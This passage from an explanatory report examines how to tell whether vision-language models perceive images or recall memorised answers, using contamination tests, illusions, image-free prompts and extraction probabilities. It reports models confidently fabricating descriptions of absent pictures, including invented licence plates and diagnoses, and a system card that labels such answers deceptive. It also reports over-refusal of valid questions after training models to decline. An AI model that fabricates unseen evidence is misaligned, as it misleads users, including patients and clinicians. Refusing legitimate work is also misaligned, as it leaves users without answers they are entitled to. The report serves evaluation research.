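$$\deg(x) = (\text{number of copies of } x \text{ in the training data}) \times (\text{number of passes})$$

The table shows models before this training and after three passes with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | MMStar, original → altered | RealWorldQA, original → altered |
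|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% → 69.3% | 52.0% → 56.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, contaminated | 54.3% → 38.2% | 79.5% → 44.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% → 78.2% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 96.0% → 63.6% | 88.9% → 61.6% |

Clean models did better on the altered pictures and contaminated ones did worse. The same happened with one and two training passes, with other training methods, and when the models had trained on paraphrased questions. The result for paraphrased questions is useful because a test that depends on exact wording could miss exposure to reworded text.

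The results show that something went wrong in the contaminated models, but the models may not have recalled the old answers. Training repeatedly on a small set of questions can also damage a model's general ability. Counting how often the wrong answers on altered pictures match the old right answers would help distinguish the two explanations, because recall should concentrate the errors on the old answer, while general damage should spread them over all the wrong options.

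### Where other detectors failed

Park and colleagues ran several existing detectors on the same contaminated models. CircularEval rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. On MMStar, it flagged LLaVA after one pass of LoRA training but not after two or three. Choice confusion replaces the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, which should make the test easier for a clean model. It missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA on MMStar but caught five of the six on RealWorldQA. Three methods based on word probabilities gave no clear signal on either test.

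The comparison is somewhat unfair to choice confusion, which lacked a good threshold. Park and colleagues count a model as contaminated only if its score on the easier test falls below its original score. On MMStar, the clean LLaVA gained 34 points from the easier options, and the contaminated versions gained between 1 and 21. With the clean model as a control, choice confusion would have separated all six.

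Their own method has the same weakness, since it also flags a model only when its score falls. Clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points on the altered MMStar pictures, so those pictures must be much easier for it. One reason is that the caption in the second step emphasises whatever the question is about. In one pair, a small, barely legible traffic sign became large and clear. On a test this much easier, a model could lose 20 points because it had memorised the originals and still score higher overall, so the method would not flag it.

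The gain also depends on the model. Park and colleagues tested four released models on the altered RealWorldQA pictures, assuming that none had seen the originals. The gains ranged from 0.7 points for InternVL-2.5 to 16.2 for Phi-3.5-Vision. The researchers take this to confirm that clean models improve. But because the gains vary so much, a drop in score is strong evidence that a model like Phi has seen the originals and only weak evidence for one like InternVL, whose small gain a slight disturbance could turn into a loss.

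A test with real photographs avoids much of this problem. NaturalBench contains pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers. Clean LLaVA scored 65.6% on one half of the pairs and 65.9% on the other, so the halves were about equally hard. After three passes of LoRA training on the first half, it scored 91.1% on that half and 57.3% on the other. This is the strongest result in the study because neither easier pictures nor the quirks of an image generator can explain the gap.

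### When the leak is a small part of training

In most of these experiments, the leaked questions were the entire training set. Even in a more realistic version that mixed six tests together, RealWorldQA made up 6.7% of the data and MMStar 13.3%. A leaked photograph makes up a far smaller share of web-scale training data.

Park and colleagues tested one diluted leak by mixing RealWorldQA into 665,000 ordinary training examples and making a single pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the altered ones, and they count the 1.8-point drop as a successful detection.

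That is a difference of eight questions out of 440. More importantly, the exposed model did no better on the leaked questions than the clean model, which scored 52.0%, so there is little sign that it remembered them. Its weaker result on altered pictures may come from chance or from another difference between the two training runs. The finding fits the evidence from text models that a single exposure in a large training set usually has little lasting effect.

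The degree of contamination doesn't account for how much other material the model trained on. It is 1 both for one pass over RealWorldQA alone and for one pass over the large mixture, but LLaVA's usual training method raised the score on the leaked questions to 56.4% in the first case and didn't raise it at all in the second. The degree also counts only exact copies, so a cropped photograph with a rewritten caption wouldn't increase it.

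The new picture also has to stay close enough to the old one to trigger the memory, which matters when testing a single photograph. In one failed case, the scene with a school bus and a black SUV changed so much that a contaminated model answered correctly. Park and colleagues found such large changes in 8 of the 440 RealWorldQA pictures and 17 of the MMStar pictures. Someone editing the Obama photograph by hand can avoid this by changing only the foot.

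### Illusions turned inside out

Optical illusions allow a tighter control. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model that answers "the same size" may have measured the circles, or it may have recognised the illusion and given the textbook answer. Drawing the same arrangement with central circles of different sizes can help show which it did.

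In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the pictures and reworded the questions for 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. To isolate the effect of memory, their test, VI-Probe, compares four kinds of picture: the classic illusion, an inverted version in which the textbook answer is wrong, and a control for each, without the elements that create the illusion. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the controls show only the two central circles. The researchers also asked each question both ways ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and counted a picture as right only if the model answered both correctly, so that a model that says "yes" to everything gets no credit.

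GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the classic illusions and 4.5% of the inverted ones. On the illusion-free controls, it scored 96.6% and 52.2%. So it often misses a real difference even then, but the illusion makes this far worse. Accuracy fell 87.3 points with the illusion and 44.3 without it, a 43-point gap that ordinary visual difficulty does not explain.

Sun and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio, the illusion multiplier:

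$$R = \frac{\left|\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{classic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{inverted}}\right|}{\left|\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{classic control}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{inverted control}}\right| + 0.001}$$

The small constant prevents division by zero. A value well above 1 is taken as a sign that memory overrides the picture, a value near 1 as a sign that the two compete, and a value below 1 as a sign of weak vision.

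| Model | Classic → inverted illusion | Matched controls | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% → 4.5% | 96.6% → 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% → 20.9% | 92.1% → 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% → 27.6% | 89.0% → 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% → 50.7% | 83.8% → 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% → 14.1% | 74.5% → 10.7% | 0.13 |

The four scores are more informative than the ratio. Haiku and the small Qwen model both have a low $R$, but for different reasons. Haiku does fairly well on the controls and shows no preference for the textbook answer. Qwen does badly on everything except the classic controls, where it can score well by answering that things are the same. Opus scored about 21 points lower with the illusion than without it, on both classic and inverted pictures. Sun and colleagues interpret the results as perception competing with memory, but the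 same numbers would appear if the extra circles and arrows made the shapes harder to compare.

Another test supports the memory explanation for GPT-5. The Müller-Lyer illusion has two equal lines with arrowheads that make one look longer. The researchers removed the lines, left only the arrowheads and asked whether the two lines were equally long. Every time, GPT-5 answered as if they were. That answer could not have come from the picture, which had no lines to compare.

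Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible. GPT-5's accuracy on the inverted size illusions rose from 2.0% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on the classic versions fell from 98.3% to 14.0%. They take the rise as proof that GPT-5 could see the difference all along, but a model that ignored the picture could produce all four numbers by switching from mostly answering "the same" to mostly answering "different". With the same instruction, GPT-5 got 100% of the classic size controls and 65.4% of the inverted ones right, so it can compare shapes when there is no illusion. The instruction doesn't seem to have helped it do so when there is one. This is a reason not to test for memory by asking a model not to use it.

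### Prior knowledge or memory of one picture

The behaviour that Sun and colleagues call memory in GPT-5 is probably not memory of any particular picture. They drew the illusions with software and varied details such as colour, so the exact images were new. GPT-5 has evidently learned that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal, a fact that appears in many books and web pages. Like a stored caption, this prior knowledge can keep the answer the same when the picture changes.

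In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one familiar feature in pictures of well-known subjects and asked models to count. The pictures included a puma with five legs, a chicken with three, and an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, as well as altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.1% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers were the usual number.

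Several details of the study suggest that the models relied on prior knowledge rather than memory of single pictures. An image generator made the animals for the test, so they had no captions online, yet the models still gave the usual number of legs. Removing the background, which also removes many clues to what the subject is, raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In each case, the answer depended on how easily the model could recognise the kind of thing in the picture.

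*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports a related result with 14 models on four parts of Vo and colleagues' test. Flipping the picture and asking the model to count "items" instead of legs improved accuracy and reduced the bias for every model. Both changes make the animal less familiar without making its legs easier to see, so the errors apparently came from familiarity.

In one part of the test, Vo and colleagues drew grids that no model could have memorised or learned about from the web. The number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and they asked the models about that cell. The models were right 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. So a model can miss a change because the rest of the picture suggests something else. This is a third explanation to rule out before attributing the error to memory.

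Vo and colleagues also tried to locate the failure inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier that used only the output of the model's image encoder told four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The information seems to reach the language model, which then fails to use it. However, the image generator had added the fifth leg in a separate editing step, so the classifier may have detected traces of editing instead of legs. The complete model was also right only 65.5% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, so poor counting explains part of the failure.

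### Wrong in the same way every time

Prior knowledge tends to produce stable errors. Vo and colleagues ran their whole test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' average accuracy was 17.9%, but on average 92.8% of the answers to a question matched the most frequent one. The models got 26.6% of the questions right in at least one run and got the rest wrong in all five. Their stated confidence averaged 91%.

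Telling the models to rely on the picture instead of prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by only 2.7.

Newer models do better on parts of the test. GPT-5 scored 30.7% overall, with 84.7% on questions about altered chess positions but only 4.8% on those about extra legs. GPT-5 is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current ones. *CounterCount* (May 2026) tested 16 models on a similar task with different pictures. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people stayed close to a perfect score. In most of the errors, the models again gave the usual count. The two tests are too different for the higher score to show progress, but the weakness clearly remained in spring 2026. Letting the models reason, or warning them that the count might be unusual, made them rely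 more on the picture.

General skill doesn't remove the problem, and may sometimes make it worse. In two families of open models that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger model gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but was trained to count, was right about the animals' legs 74.4% of the time.

### A test for the Obama photograph

Suppose an investigator removes Obama's foot from the photograph and the model still says that someone is pressing on the scale. The edited picture doesn't show this, but the answer may not come from Karpathy's post either, because a man on a scale surrounded by laughing colleagues suggests a prank even if no foot is visible.

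To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator needs a second photograph of the same kind of scene that the model can't have seen. The staged picture of a friend on a scale would do if it also includes laughing onlookers. The investigator edits the foot out of both photographs and asks the same question ten times for each version. The table gives invented counts of the runs in which the model mentions a foot on the scale.

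| Photograph | Foot visible | Foot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| New, staged | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Here the model's answers follow the picture for the new scene but mostly don't for the famous one. General knowledge about pranks can't explain the difference, because it applies equally to both. If the model had also mentioned the foot seven times for the edited staged picture, that knowledge would be enough to explain the result. If it had mentioned the foot once for each edited picture, its answers about this detail would be grounded in the picture, although it might still have the caption stored.

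As a control for the edit, the investigator can remove an irrelevant object of about the same size, such as an onlooker's shoe, and check that the model still mentions the foot on the scale. If it doesn't, the editing has disturbed the picture in some other way.

A result like the one in the table would still not show whether the model had trained on the photograph together with its caption or only on text about Obama, a scale and a toe. Replacing Obama's face with a stranger's in the edited photograph would help narrow this down. If the model then stops telling the story, recognising Obama probably triggered it, and the model could have learned it from text alone. If the model still tells the story, it must be responding to something else in the scene, which makes it more likely that it trained on the photograph itself.

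## Asking the question without the picture

Leaving out the whole Obama photograph and giving the model only the question is a cruder test than editing out the toe. If the model still explains the joke, the explanation can't have come from the pixels.

### What to send instead

The investigator asks the model the same question with the real picture, with no picture, with a blank one and with an unrelated one, about ten times each. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, used two further replacements: the real picture cut into squares and shuffled, and a similar-looking picture for which the question has a different right answer.

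| What the model receives | What it can still use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | The words of the question | Some models decline, and a refusal usually counts as wrong |
| A blank picture | The words, and the fact that a picture arrived | A plain grey picture is unlike most training pictures |
| The real picture, shuffled | The words, colours and textures | A small object can survive inside one square |
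| An unrelated picture, such as a cat | The words, and signs that the picture doesn't fit | The model may notice the mismatch |
| A look-alike with a different right answer | Everything except the decisive detail | Someone has to find it and know its right answer |

For the Obama photograph, the look-alike could be the staged picture of a friend on a scale, with no foot pressing on it.

Using a blank picture instead of leaving the picture out can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 56.5% of Zafar and colleagues' 400 medical questions right with the real pictures, 43.5% with blank ones and 34.5% with none. A version with extra training on medical pictures got 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8%. Blank pictures lowered both models' scores by about 13 points. Leaving the picture out lowered the original's score by 22 points and the retrained version's by only 4, so this control alone would suggest that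 the retrained version hardly uses pictures. But the two models may behave differently when they receive no picture.

The wording of the question also affects what the test measures. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), the researchers removed an input together with its entry in the prompt's list of inputs, so the prompt never referred to something missing. This shows what the model can infer from the remaining text. If the question still says "in this picture", the test shows whether the model detects that there is no picture.

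A model that uses images can still give the same answer when the image is replaced, so unchanged answers are easy to misread. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, three models that do use X-rays answered "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. These models kept 25% to 41% of their right answers because "no" had been right.

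To get round this, the researchers swapped X-rays between patients. They counted how often a correct answer changed when both patients had the condition in question or both lacked it, and how often it changed when only one had it. A perfect model would change its answer 0% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

| System | Changed, same case | Changed, opposite case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
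| Classifier that uses only the X-ray | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases, so the X-ray affected its answers but didn't guide them towards the correct ones. The classifier used only the X-ray, yet it kept about 40% of its right answers when the correct answer was reversed, because it misread many of the new X-rays. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the picture.

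### Confident descriptions of absent pictures

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any picture. They call it a mirage when a model describes the absent picture without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. A common test instruction, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

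The models often invented precise details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the size of a crowd as 98 people. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A judge model counted every answer that didn't flag a missing picture or express uncertainty, so the rate can also include short answers that describe very little.

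Asadi and colleagues then measured how much the invented answers vary. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, changing only the random seed. They attached no picture, but included the line "number of image attachments: 1" in the prompt to imitate what a model receives after a real upload. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were more frequent. Common ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

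Since the input never changed, these 200 runs show how widely a model's answers can spread when it has no visual evidence. An investigator can compare that spread with the spread of answers for real pictures. If the diagnoses for a real X-ray have the same spread as the diagnoses for no X-ray, the X-ray probably has little influence on them.

Mirages were less common in chat apps than through developer interfaces, but mentioning an attachment produced similar rates in both.

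### Test scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established tests without the pictures or videos. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top.

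These percentages are not adjusted for lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the pictures could score about 50% without them by guessing at random, and so keep 71% of its accuracy. The table gives accuracy with and without pictures for three of the other tests, on microscopy, medicine and college subjects. The figures without pictures come from the published counts of right answers.

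| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 76.0% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 68.0% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

Without the pictures, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, and subtracting that from its accuracy with and without pictures lowers the share to 52%. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model on every test, accuracy without pictures exceeded the accuracy that pictures added. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without pictures and gained 36.7 points from them.

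Even so, the models answered far more questions correctly without pictures than they would have by chance. The newer *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on scientific questions and found a similar pattern. They got 35.5% right with images and 21.0% without, although the question format differed slightly between the two conditions for ten of the models. Only 9.2% of the answers without images mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing.

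When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 and better in five. They suggest that a model behaving as if it can see uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess. The extra instruction may instead have changed the model's reasoning in other ways. Either way, an investigator who only tells a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the picture, and should also try the unaltered question.

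### Why success without the picture does not prove memorisation

A model that answers correctly without the picture may have memorised the question and its answer, but it may also have used clues in the wording. To test how well a model could do with clues alone, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On a private part of the test, the model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

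The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, and the private questions were not in its further training data, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned patterns that the training and test questions share. For example, if the right option is usually the most detailed one, a model can learn to choose it without knowing anything about the patient.

The small model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had been trained on 100,000 questions in the same style. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA contains such patterns, but weaker evidence that frontier models rely on them.

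Sometimes the correct answers follow a very simple pattern. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, a medical model that received no X-rays scored 91.8% on questions about findings that were all present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

One result from Asadi and colleagues does point towards leakage. Without pictures, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate on MicroVQA when the prompt included the sentence "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset", and naming MedXpertQA-MM had the same effect on that test. They suggest that the model had learned the structure of these datasets from public training material and leaked test questions.

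That is plausible, but a name can help in other ways. "MicroVQA" suggests microscopy, and mentioning a test may make the model more willing to choose an option instead of asking for the picture. To help separate these explanations, an investigator could try an invented dataset name that is equally informative, and unpublished questions written in the same style as the real ones. If only the real name helps, and only on published questions, leakage becomes much more likely. The prompts for all six tests named the dataset, so the 70% to 80% already includes any such boost.

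A model that fails without the picture may still have memorised the answer, because the picture may be what triggers the memory. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, Donut lost nearly all its memorised answers when the questions came with a different document. Likewise, a model that has memorised the story of Obama's toe may produce it only when given the photograph.

This test works best with a neutral question. "Why are they laughing at the man on the scale?" already describes much of the scene. If a model receives only "What is happening in this picture?", without the image, and describes Obama's toe on the scale, that detail can't have come from the question. The model must have learned the story in training, perhaps from text alone.

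### Stable answers that do not depend on the picture

Changes to a picture can't affect a model that ignores it, so that model may seem more reliable than one that uses the picture. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested five versions of two medical models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They reworded each question five times, recorded whether any answer changed, and then asked the original question without the X-ray.

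The table shows the results for PadChest, a Spanish collection. The third column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer without the X-ray | Never flipped and same without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 81.7% | 42.9% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-4B, part of the model trained for consistency | 43.6% | 71.8% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained for consistency | 23.8% | 78.5% | 60.7% |
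| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained for consistency | 25.4% | 64.9% | 44.7% |

LLaVA-Rad had the lowest flip rate and almost never needed the X-ray to reach its answer. Across both collections, the correlation between the flip rate and the share in the last column was −0.89. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the last column can only include questions that didn't flip. The correlation with the third column is still about −0.83. These figures come from only ten data points and two families of models, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

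Training MedGemma to give consistent answers made its answers depend less on the X-ray. Such training rewards agreement between answers, which a model can achieve by relying on the question alone. After the same kind of training, however, LLaVA-Rad changed its answers more often and relied more on the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan call the answers in the last column "Dangerous", which is sometimes too harsh. About 81% of the right answers in PadChest are "yes". If a model answered every question correctly with the X-ray and always said "yes" without it, its answers would match on about 81% of the questions, and all of those answers would look dangerous. But when the researchers substituted random X-rays, 78% to 97% of the "Dangerous" answers stayed the same, which suggests that the models were making little use of the X-ray.

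### Filtering the questions

One remedy is to remove questions that models can answer without the picture. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes MMStar, a benchmark for which people reviewed every question to make sure it needed the picture. The best of 16 models averaged less than 60% on it.

A fixed set of questions becomes less reliable as models improve and the questions spread across the web. MMMU-Pro also excluded questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 later answered 47.9% of the remaining ones correctly without the pictures.

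Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, repeats the filtering for each new group of models:

1. Every model answers the whole test without pictures.
2. The investigator removes each question that at least one model got right.
3. As an option, a text-only model trained on similar questions helps find more to remove.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions with pictures.

Without the optional step, this filter removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three tests listed in the table of scores. The models may have answered many of those questions by lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. The filter also removes questions that a model can answer either from the text or from the picture.

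The scores that remain are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than random guessing. The filter keeps only questions the models got wrong without pictures, so a model that ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering. They note that rankings changed on two of the three tests, but the margins were small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1% on 428 questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

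Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues argue in *Mirage Probes* (2026) that better questions can solve only part of the problem. They distinguish between models that guess from the text and models that form something like a false picture internally and answer from that. They could partly predict which answers would have been much the same without the picture by looking at the internal activity of two open models. This result fits their distinction but doesn't establish it, and they leave testing cause and effect to later work.

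### Training models to decline

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to notice a missing picture. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the best model that ignores pictures has a higher training error than the best model overall by exactly

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the picture. $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is the information the picture adds to the question. If half the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", a clear picture adds 1 bit. If 95% are "yes", it adds only 0.29 bits, and a model can ignore the picture and do almost as well. Ordinary training examples also never include a missing or mismatched picture, so they don't train the model to handle either case.

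Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. They paired each training question with its real picture, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field, and trained ten open models to decline in the last three cases. The table shows the average over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answered as if a blank picture were valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
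| Did the same with a wrong picture from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Did the same with a wrong picture from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Failed to answer although the picture was valid | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The overall rate of unsupported answers fell for all ten models, from 45–88% to 3–18%. Human checks suggest that the judge model overcounted, so the true rates are probably lower. The drawback, failure to answer questions with valid pictures, varied widely. One version of InternVL3 had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 2.9%, but failed to answer 44.3% of the questions with valid pictures.

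The models learned mainly to reject the kinds of invalid picture included in their examples. When the researchers used blank pictures as the only invalid examples, the model declined every blank picture in the test but treated 91.6% of the wrong pictures as valid. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found a similar weakness in three frontier models, which declined when evidence was absent but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence.

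OpenAI used related training for GPT-5, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, including when a picture was missing. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the charts removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 9% of GPT-5's answers were deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, under strict output rules, GPT-5.1 answered despite the missing chart 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. Under more lenient rules, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. An instruction such as "Only output an integer" does not allow a model to report a missing chart, and GPT-5.2 gave priority to the instruction. An investigator should therefore always allow an answer such as "no picture received".

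Some later models do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing content in 93.8% of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. These prompts were not limited to pictures.

### When a failed upload looks like random variation

If an app loses the picture before it reaches the model, the model can still write a fluent description of the wrong thing. Suppose this happens in one run out of ten, and the model describes the picture well in the other nine. An investigator may blame the bad description on the random choice of words. Lowering the temperature won't help, because the picture will still be missing from one run in ten.

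Recorded token counts can reveal a lost picture, since with Gemma 3 a request without its picture is about 256 tokens shorter than the others. If the app hides these counts, the investigator can ask the question ten times with no picture and compare the answers with the bad description. A close resemblance is a reason to suspect a lost picture, but not proof, because a model that received the picture and ignored it could write the same thing. Either could explain the nonexistent cat in the GDELT Project's test.

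## Whether memorisation can explain a good answer in one run and a poor one in the next

If a model explains the joke in the Obama photograph in one run and misses it in the next, the variation can look like evidence against memorisation. Training on a caption makes its words more probable, so a model that has strongly memorised the caption should produce it nearly every time. If the model had a 90% chance of producing the caption in each run, it would produce it in 12 or fewer of 20 runs in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20.

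Experiments with text support this argument for strong memories. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, gave three language models the beginnings of 50,000 web passages and calculated the probability of the next 32 tokens. They then put another document in front of each passage and recalculated the probability. Passages far from the researchers' cut-off for memorisation almost never crossed it, but those close to it often did, in both directions.

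The argument doesn't work for weakly memorised captions. Suppose a model gives each token of a 20-token caption a probability of 86%. Each token is the most likely option at its position, but the model will reproduce the whole caption in only $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%, of its runs, so a user might see it once and not again for weeks.

### The chance of seeing a memorised text

Researchers used to test for memorisation mostly by giving a model the start of a training text at temperature 0 and checking whether it continued word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with a probability. If a text has a chance $q$ of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs follows the same rule as pass@k for a single item:

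$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

To see the text with probability $p$, an investigator therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

| Chance per run | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 230 |
| 5% | 64% | 45 |
| 16% | 97% | 14 |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 3 |

At $q = 5\%$, someone who stops after 20 runs has a 36% chance of never seeing the text.

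A good answer that disappears at temperature 0 may still have come from memory, because a single token can decide whether a model reproduces a memorised text. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an open language model, the first 50 tokens of a training text. The model's first choice matched the original for the next 36 tokens, but the token after that was only its second choice. At temperature 0, the model always picked its first choice instead and drifted away from the text. With random sampling, it reproduced the 50 tokens after the prompt exactly in 16.2% of runs.

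Weak memories seem to be much more common than strong ones. The smaller Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from its training data at temperature 0, but could reproduce 9.04% given enough runs. After about 17 runs, 1.3% of the emails had at least an even chance of having appeared, which by the formula means a chance of at least about 4% per run. Roughly six in seven of the emails the model could reproduce therefore had a lower chance.

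To check that these weren't lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test on emails the model had not seen. Only 0.3% of those emails had a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 runs, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection and differ from office correspondence, but the gap is large enough that luck can't explain most of the matches.

A weakly memorised caption can't explain frequent good answers, however. If it appears in 5% of runs, it will turn up once in 20 runs on average. To account for 12 good answers out of 20, it would have to appear in about 60% of runs, or between 39% and 78% after allowing for sampling error.

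The estimate of $q$ also depends on what counts as a match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produced the exact next passage with a probability of 14.3%. Also counting two versions with slightly different wording raised the total to 35.8%. An investigator who counted only exact matches would conclude that the model recalled the passage in one run out of seven, rather than more than one out of three.

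With an open model, you can calculate $q$ for an exact text without counting runs, by passing the text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this method. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the same framework to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

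These calculations can also detect memorised text that would never appear in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B can't have seen. By that comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But even with 100,000 runs for each passage, only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word. Twenty runs with no trace of a caption are therefore very weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it, although they do limit how many of the good answers a stored caption can explain.

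### What carries over to captions

The formula applies to anything a model either does or doesn't do in a run, so an investigator can use it for a whole caption or for one detail, such as the date of the Obama photograph. But the runs must be independent. If a server fault loses every picture for ten minutes, the bad answers will cluster, and the formula will give the wrong chance of seeing one.

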